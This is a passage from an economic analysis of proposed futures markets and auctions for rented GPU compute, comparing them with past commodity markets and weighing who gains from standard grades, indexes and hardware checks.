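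Critics objected that chips differed by manufacturer, speed, design and packaging. Texas Instruments, Hitachi America and Hewlett-Packard said they would not take part. Texas Instruments already shared the risk in another way. Some of its largest customers paid in advance, which helped it build factories, and in return it guaranteed them chips in a shortage. AI companies that sign multi-year contracts with neoclouds make a similar bargain.

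Both plans had lapsed by April 1991. The Pacific exchange blamed the cost of setting up futures trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Studies Computer Chip Trading*. The Chicago Board of Trade was then working on its own contract but struggled to decide which chip to specify, because one-megabit chips were the standard but four-megabit chips would soon be just as economical.

Singapore's exchange made the next serious attempt at DRAM futures. It published draft terms in October 2002 and hired a chip-trading platform to win over the industry. In an announcement on Mondo Visione, it called the industry's support key to the contract's success. In March 2003 it postponed the launch by a quarter and cut the contract from 10,000 chips to 1,000 (Mondo Visione, *SGX To Launch DRAM Futures In 2Q Of This Year*, 2003). That December the Taiwan Futures Exchange was also planning DRAM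 futures, and its chairman was visiting chip makers and computer companies to create a price index first (Ben, *TFE to launch DRAM futures next year*, 2003). None of these efforts seems to have produced a lasting market. When Architect announced futures on GPU rents and DRAM prices in January 2026, *Architect to launch futures on GPU and DRAM prices* (Lai, 2026) still called the product the first of its kind.

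Each specification went out of date within a few years, which was a real technical problem. But a memory chip is better suited to futures trading than a GPU-hour, because buyers can test, store and resell it. The industry's structure was probably the greater obstacle. Samsung and other large makers later pleaded guilty to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002, just before Singapore's attempt, and suppliers who can influence a price have less need to hedge it. Supply is still concentrated. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together had 90% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures in Global Times' *CXMT's innovative 4F² DRAM marks breakthrough in China's push into server memory*.

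### How close is each comparison?

| Market | Standard before futures? | Reliable checking before futures? | What compute has in common | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago grain | Yes, from 1857 | No, only in the 1870s | Sellers control the goods and the records | Owners can store grain and inspect it again |
| New Orleans cotton | Yes | Experts checked each delivery | Separate units of uneven quality | A bale can wait for an inspector |
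| US electricity | Yes | Yes, by meter | Costly or impossible to store; price depends on place | A grid operator measures and balances supply |
| Sea freight | Yes, by four months | Brokers' estimates; no delivery to check | A service in which no two units match | Brokers see many deals, and ships change slowly |
| Bandwidth | Yes | Buyers could test a line | Heavy investment, fast technical change | A line's value depends less on the buyer's software |
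| Memory chips | Only for one generation at a time | Buyers could test a chip | Few makers, short product cycles | Owners can store and resell chips |
| LIBOR | A shared definition, but estimated rates | No | Prices may come from interested parties | Compute indexes can use completed rentals |

Freight is the nearest precedent for cash-settled contracts such as CME's. It suggests that an exchange can begin with a narrow, clearly defined benchmark and no test of delivery, provided that the people who supply the prices know the trade and do not profit from distorting them. For physical delivery, cotton is a better model than grain, because cotton inspectors examined the particular goods that changed hands. Compute would need to be inspected throughout the rental.

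## Who gains from solving these problems, and who gains from leaving them unsolved?

Lenders, smaller clouds and startups would gain if anyone could compare and check GPU-hours, but the companies that control most of the supply may earn more if their GPU-hours stay hard to compare. Chicago's grain trade had a similar split. Elevator owners profited from bad grain inspection, and the merchants it hurt needed the state's help to end it.

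### Lenders and smaller clouds

If a cloud company defaults on a loan, the lender can try to recover its money from the GPUs and the customers' rental agreements. BCG considers both hard to value, because new chips arrive about every two years and the agreements are often with only one or two customers. H100 rents fell from around $8 an hour in early 2024 to $1.96 in late 2025, then recovered to $2.64 by April 2026. If an H100 costs 90 cents an hour to house, power and maintain, a drop from $2.64 to $1.96 would cut the income available for loan payments by 39%.

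BCG estimates that a reliable forward curve would save data-centre companies $116 billion in interest, or about $26 billion a year. It assumes $3.6 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2030, with 70% borrowed for 4.5 years. If the borrowers repay in equal instalments, the saving implies an interest rate about two percentage points lower. For a small cloud provider that owes $20 million on 1,000 GPUs, that reduction would save at most $400,000 a year, or less than 5 cents per GPU-hour.

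The estimate is based on the gap between loans to companies such as CoreWeave and xAI and ordinary investment-grade loans. Part of that gap exists because the borrowers depend on a few customers, and a forward curve cannot change that. BCG also expects hedging to make revenue as certain as a long customer contract would, but a cash-settled future fixes only the price. Suppose a cloud sells futures on all its hours at $3.00, the index settles at $2.40, and 30% of its machines stand idle. Averaged over all its hours, it earns $0.60 from the futures and $1.68 in rent, or $2.28 in total, while a solvent customer with a fixed commitment would have paid $3.00.

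Smaller clouds may gain more from being trusted than from cheaper loans. Burch and Margulies (2026) count the shoemaker Allbirds and a whiskey importer among the new entrants, and customers have good reason to be wary of such companies. Suppose one of them runs 1,000 GPUs well but can charge only $2.20 an hour because buyers can't tell that it does, while well-known clouds get $2.50. A 72-hour test would use $158,400 of rental time. If the result closed the price gap, the company would earn another $219,000 every month. Badly run clouds would lose the customers who now mistake them for good ones.

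### Startups and large buyers

Many startups need GPUs for a few months and can't predict how many. Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* describes buyers who rent clusters without the network or storage they need, or lose their GPUs to a higher bidder. Brokers have begun to serve these startups, including Ornn, which finds neocloud capacity for those that will pay for short contracts, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*.

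The right to resell would also help buyers. Suppose a startup reserves 64 H100s for a year at $2.50 an hour each and needs them for only six months. The unused half costs $700,800, and reselling it at $1.80 would recover about $505,000. BCG writes that such a buyer can now do little except sell the time back to the original provider. SF Compute's marketplace is an exception because it has resale built in. Resale rights also give buyers a reason to care about grades, since a company that may have to sell its GPU-hours will prefer a grade that other companies recognise. Providers have reason to refuse resale, since resold hours compete with their own and may go to a customer they would have turned away.

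The largest AI developers would benefit from lower prices too. BCG thinks AI labs and other large users could capture most of the $22–34 billion a year that better trading in rented compute might yield by 2030. But this figure comes from a general rule that arbitrage can capture 3–4% of any market, which is weak evidence about compute.

### The firms that would run the market

Exchanges earn fees on each trade, index firms sell data and licences, and trading firms profit from price differences. Some companies would earn in several of these ways. Kutler (2026), in *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?*, reports that DRW backs both Silicon Data and the marketplace Compute Exchange, whose data Silicon Data uses in its indexes. DRW's founder, Don Wilson, started Compute Exchange with the investor Suna Said and Carmen Li, who runs both companies. CME's venture arm invested in Silicon Data in August, alongside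 DRW and the trading firms Jump and Wintermute.

That month Wilson called it a mistake to delay CME's futures with a long comment period. He argued that hedging would lower the cost of capital and help the United States compete with China. He also said the indexes were robust and hard to manipulate. He may be right, but he has a stake in the index, the marketplace and the trading.

These firms need a reference price that traders will accept. They have less reason to pay for hardware tests, because a cash-settled contract never delivers the hardware. Two investors told Newcomer that they had passed on deals because they weren't sure that compute could trade like a commodity or that the shortage would last.

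### CoreWeave, the hyperscalers and Nvidia

Friedman argues that CoreWeave's valuation depends on investors not seeing compute as a commodity. Investors assume that CoreWeave's GPUs will stay useful for years, that rivals can't match its skill at running them, and that its contracts protect its income. These assumptions have lowered its cost of capital, and it had already raised more than $21 billion that year when Friedman was writing. If compute became a commodity, CoreWeave would have to accept the market price and write off its chips faster, and investors would value it more like a utility than a software company.

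The useful life a company assumes for its GPUs makes a large difference to its reported profit. A $30,000 GPU costs 57 cents an hour if its owner writes it off over six years, as CoreWeave does, and $1.14 over three. The investment firm Social Capital cites estimates of useful life from two or three years (the investor Michael Burry) to as many as fifteen (Gavin Baker of the fund manager Atreides). Futures prices would show what traders expect an old chip to earn, and low prices would be embarrassing for a company that assumes a long life.

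CoreWeave cites performance to explain its position. In March 2026 McBee repeated his argument about operators' skill, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Conference*, an automatically generated summary. He added that customers also request older chips, often because they engineered their software for a particular system. CoreWeave's capacity for 2026 was largely sold out and its contracts mostly ran for five years, some for six, so it had little need for a public price.

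Friedman and McBee can both be right, since the differences between clusters are real and CoreWeave profits from stressing them. CoreWeave doesn't object to every comparison. McBee cited research by SemiAnalysis, and *An Interview with CoreWeave Executives* (Kim, 2026) noted in June that CoreWeave was then the only company with SemiAnalysis' top rating. A rating with several levels helps the best operator charge more, while a grade would treat CoreWeave the same as a provider that barely met it. CoreWeave's interest may change when today's contracts end, because a chip depreciated over six years and rented out on a five-year contract still has a year left to earn market rents.

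Hyperscalers charge roughly three times neocloud rates for the same chip, according to Social Capital. If a neocloud charges $2.50 an hour, the difference on 1,000 GPUs comes to $3.65 million a month. Some of that pays for support, security and other services, but a public price would make customers ask about the rest. Li said in a CME Group (2026) announcement that two companies could pay wildly different prices for the same capacity without knowing which had the better deal. Salmon (2025), in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, thinks that providers enjoy this pricing power but would also love to compete for every contract in the world. Hyperscalers also rent from CoreWeave, so they would benefit from a public price as customers.

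Nvidia probably gains from contracts that name its chips, because companies that can borrow against GPUs will buy more of them. In August its chief executive called compute an investable asset class in a post about a $500 billion financing deal with six financial firms, according to Axios' *The push to create a futures market for AI compute*. Nvidia has less to gain from a common unit that lets AMD's chips meet the same contract.

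Futures could make some providers more secretive, because a provider that dislikes being compared with others can stop posting prices. The CFTC asks whether a contract that settles on a published index would change what providers disclose about their rates, utilisation and committed capacity.

### Why a useful standard may not appear

Suppose a standard test costs $10 million to develop and is worth $500,000 to each of 40 small clouds. Together they would gain $20 million, but none would gain enough to justify paying for it alone, and each can use the finished test whether or not it contributed. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that groups overcome this problem more easily when one member gains enough to cover the whole cost. In compute, the companies that could afford to fund a test mostly have the least to gain from it. BCG says data-centre companies have had little reason to support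 open benchmarks, though some might if doing so lowered their borrowing costs or won customers from less transparent rivals.

Large buyers can inspect what they rent themselves. A three-year rental of 10,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour costs $657 million, so a $2 million inspection adds 0.3%. A startup that rents 64 GPUs for three months pays about $350,000 and could not afford the same inspection. The large buyer has no reason to publish its results, because doing so would help its competitors.

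Exchanges are willing to pay for a standard, but CME, ICE and Nodal have chosen different index publishers, and each wants its choice to become the standard. Traders prefer the busiest contract, so the exchange that attracts them could collect most of the fees, and an exchange that adopted a rival's index would give up its chance at those fees.

Shipping went through a similar contest. In 1760, customers of Lloyd's coffee house in London, where marine insurers did business, set up a society to publish a register of ships and their condition. Shipowners who disliked its grades started a rival register in 1799. The two competed until both were short of money, then merged in 1834.

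### Who could pay for the checks?

A provider with good machines has a reason to pay for certification. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if proof is cheap, the best seller proves its quality, then the next best does, until buyers assume that any seller without proof is hiding poor quality. This requires a test that buyers recognise, so somebody still has to write the standard. An inspector whose income comes from sellers may also hesitate to fail them, as critics said of credit-rating agencies after 2008. An exchange could reduce that risk by choosing the inspector and charging sellers a fixed fee.

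Lenders can make checks a condition of a loan. For example, a covenant could require the borrower's GPUs to pass a burn-in test every year and its debt to stay below 75% of their value, calculated from a rent index. If a company owes 60% of the GPUs' value and that value falls by 26%, its debt rises to 81% and it has to repay part of the loan or pledge more collateral. The debt limit protects the lender, but it can force companies to sell GPUs into a falling market. It also gives borrowers a reason to push the index up.

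In 1894, American fire insurers funded the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because faulty electrical equipment was costing them money. A company that insured customers against lost GPU-hours would likewise want to inspect clusters and charge careful operators less.

The premium is hard to set. Suppose a 1,000-GPU cluster has a 2% chance each month of losing a week, which would cost $504,000 at $3.00 per GPU-hour. The expected loss is 1.4 cents per GPU-hour, but it would be 14 cents if the chance were 20%. Published assumptions about GPU failures also differ by about a factor of ten. A faulty software update could also hit many insured clusters at once.

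A deposit that the seller forfeits on failure doesn't depend on such estimates, but it ties up money that small cloud providers are short of. The size of the deposit depends on how often somebody checks the seller. A bank could guarantee the deposit for a fee, and would then have its own reason to inspect the seller.

Reputation favours established companies, because a new cloud can't point to years of good service. It can instead sell through a marketplace such as SF Compute, which tests the machines and then runs them itself.

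### Auctions for bundles and substitutes

Milgrom, who shared the 2020 Nobel prize in economics for his work on auctions, also co-founded Auctionomics, which designed a US auction of broadcasters' radio spectrum. In July 2025 Auctionomics and OneChronos, which runs a trading venue for US shares, announced a plan for a compute market that doesn't rely on a single grade. It would use combinatorial auctions, in which buyers can bid on whole bundles and name substitutes.

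Salmon gives the example of a buyer who would prefer B200s but would accept more hours on H100s for slightly less money. Another buyer might insist on an unbroken stretch of time, or agree to pause when someone else needs the machines urgently. Suppose sellers offer 100 B200s and 200 H100s for a week and receive these bids:

| Buyer | Bid for the week |
|---|---|
| A | $80,000 for 100 B200s, or $76,000 for 200 H100s |
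| B | $75,000 for 100 B200s |
| C | $30,000 for 100 H100s |

If the B200s simply went to the highest bidder, A would take them and C would rent half the H100s, for a total of $110,000. The combinatorial auction gives A the H100s and B the B200s, for $151,000. In general, it looks for the combination of bids that maximises

Σᵢ Σⱼ *v*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ,

where *v*ᵢⱼ is buyer *i*'s offer for its alternative *j*, and *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the auction accepts the offer and 0 if not. It can accept only one alternative from each buyer and can't hand out more GPUs than the sellers have. The search becomes hard quickly, because 20 separate lots can form more than a million bundles. OneChronos says that machine learning made such auctions fast enough for financial markets in 2016.

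Bidding on bundles lets each buyer decide how much less to pay for an unreliable cluster, so the market doesn't need a fixed discount for reliability. A company with a 1,000-GPU training job can bid 38 cents less for a failure-prone cluster, while one with an eight-GPU job can bid almost the same for either. Bundles also prevent a buyer who needs 1,000 connected GPUs from winning only 600.

But the auction may not produce a price per GPU-hour that an index could use. Suppose D offers $3,000 for two servers together and nothing for one, and E offers $2,000 for either server. D should win both. E would want a server at any price below $2,000, so each would have to cost at least that much, and D would then owe at least $4,000, more than it offered. The auction can charge D a price for the pair, but no price per server is consistent with D winning both.

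Verification also remains a problem. If a seller exaggerates the speed of its network, the auction will match the wrong buyer with the cluster. Buyers could bid less for sellers they don't know, but that would bring back the small clouds' problem. Somebody must define the lots, too. Auctionomics' chief executive, Silvia Console Battilana, told Upstarts Media that her team had spent much of its time working out exactly what was for sale. Milgrom would not explain the resulting "building block" in detail, so outsiders can't judge how much of a cluster's quality it describes.

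The companies first planned an off-exchange market in forwards, and in September 2025 they hinted to Salmon that it was about to launch. OneChronos later applied to run a futures exchange, and DeFi Rate's *17 DCM Filings Signal Faster CFTC Approvals, Swelling Prediction Market Pipeline* listed the application as pending in spring 2026. Axios reported in August that OneChronos was still waiting for approval and expected to open the exchange before the end of the year. It appears not to have launched by early December.

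Simpler auctions already exist. Compute Exchange told Upstarts Media that it held one in early 2025. In August 2026 the cloud company Fluence opened auctions for reserved clusters with more than 6,000 GPUs in 13 countries, according to its press release in Fortune (2026).

### The AI Action Plan

The United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) addresses the difficulty startups and academics have in getting compute. Companies that want large amounts must often sign long contracts with hyperscalers, which most academics and many startups can't afford. The plan recommends a better financial market for compute, modelled on spot and forward markets for commodities, but sets no deadline or budget for it.

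*Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* calls the mechanism an intriguing "black box". Neoclouds build large clusters only after a big AI lab commits to at least three years, and almost no capacity is left for anyone else when the site opens. A forward price could create spare GPUs only indirectly, if lenders accepted futures in place of a long customer contract. CME's 36 monthly expiries would cover the usual three years, but the neocloud would still bear the risk of idle machines, so lenders would probably want it to have some customers as well.

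The government could help more directly as a buyer, by requiring every cluster it rents for researchers to pass a published test and releasing the results. Taxpayers would pay for the test once, and every startup could use it. The plan recommends that agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias, but it proposes no similar condition for buying compute.

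### What companies have adopted so far

| Arrangement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rent indexes | Several firms publish them |
| Hardware tests | SF Compute requires them of suppliers, and Nvidia validates partners' clusters |
| Auctions of reserved clusters | Fluence has opened one |
| Bundle auctions | OneChronos has announced them |
| Compute futures | Trading has opened in Cyprus, and US exchanges await clearance |
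| Swapping futures for real capacity | Architect and Compute Desk plan it |
| Long contracts priced from an index | BCG proposes them |

Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* describes the plan to swap futures for real capacity, which would let two traders close their futures positions by arranging a GPU rental between themselves. Because the traders could agree on a particular cluster, the exchange wouldn't need a delivery grade.

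Lenders can already use Ornn's index as a benchmark, according to Axios' *Wall Street wants to trade AI compute like oil* (2026), and Ornn operates under an exemption for small volumes. A loan whose size or interest rate depended on the index would be stronger evidence of trust than the index's availability.

Under BCG's proposal, customers with ordinary rental contracts would pay Ornn's H100 index price plus a premium for the provider's quality, instead of a fixed rate. The customer and provider would agree on the premium once, when they sign. With a premium of 20 cents, a fall in the index from $2.64 to $1.96 would lower the rent from $2.84 to $2.16. Most loans and rental contracts are private, so it is unclear how many already contain such a clause.
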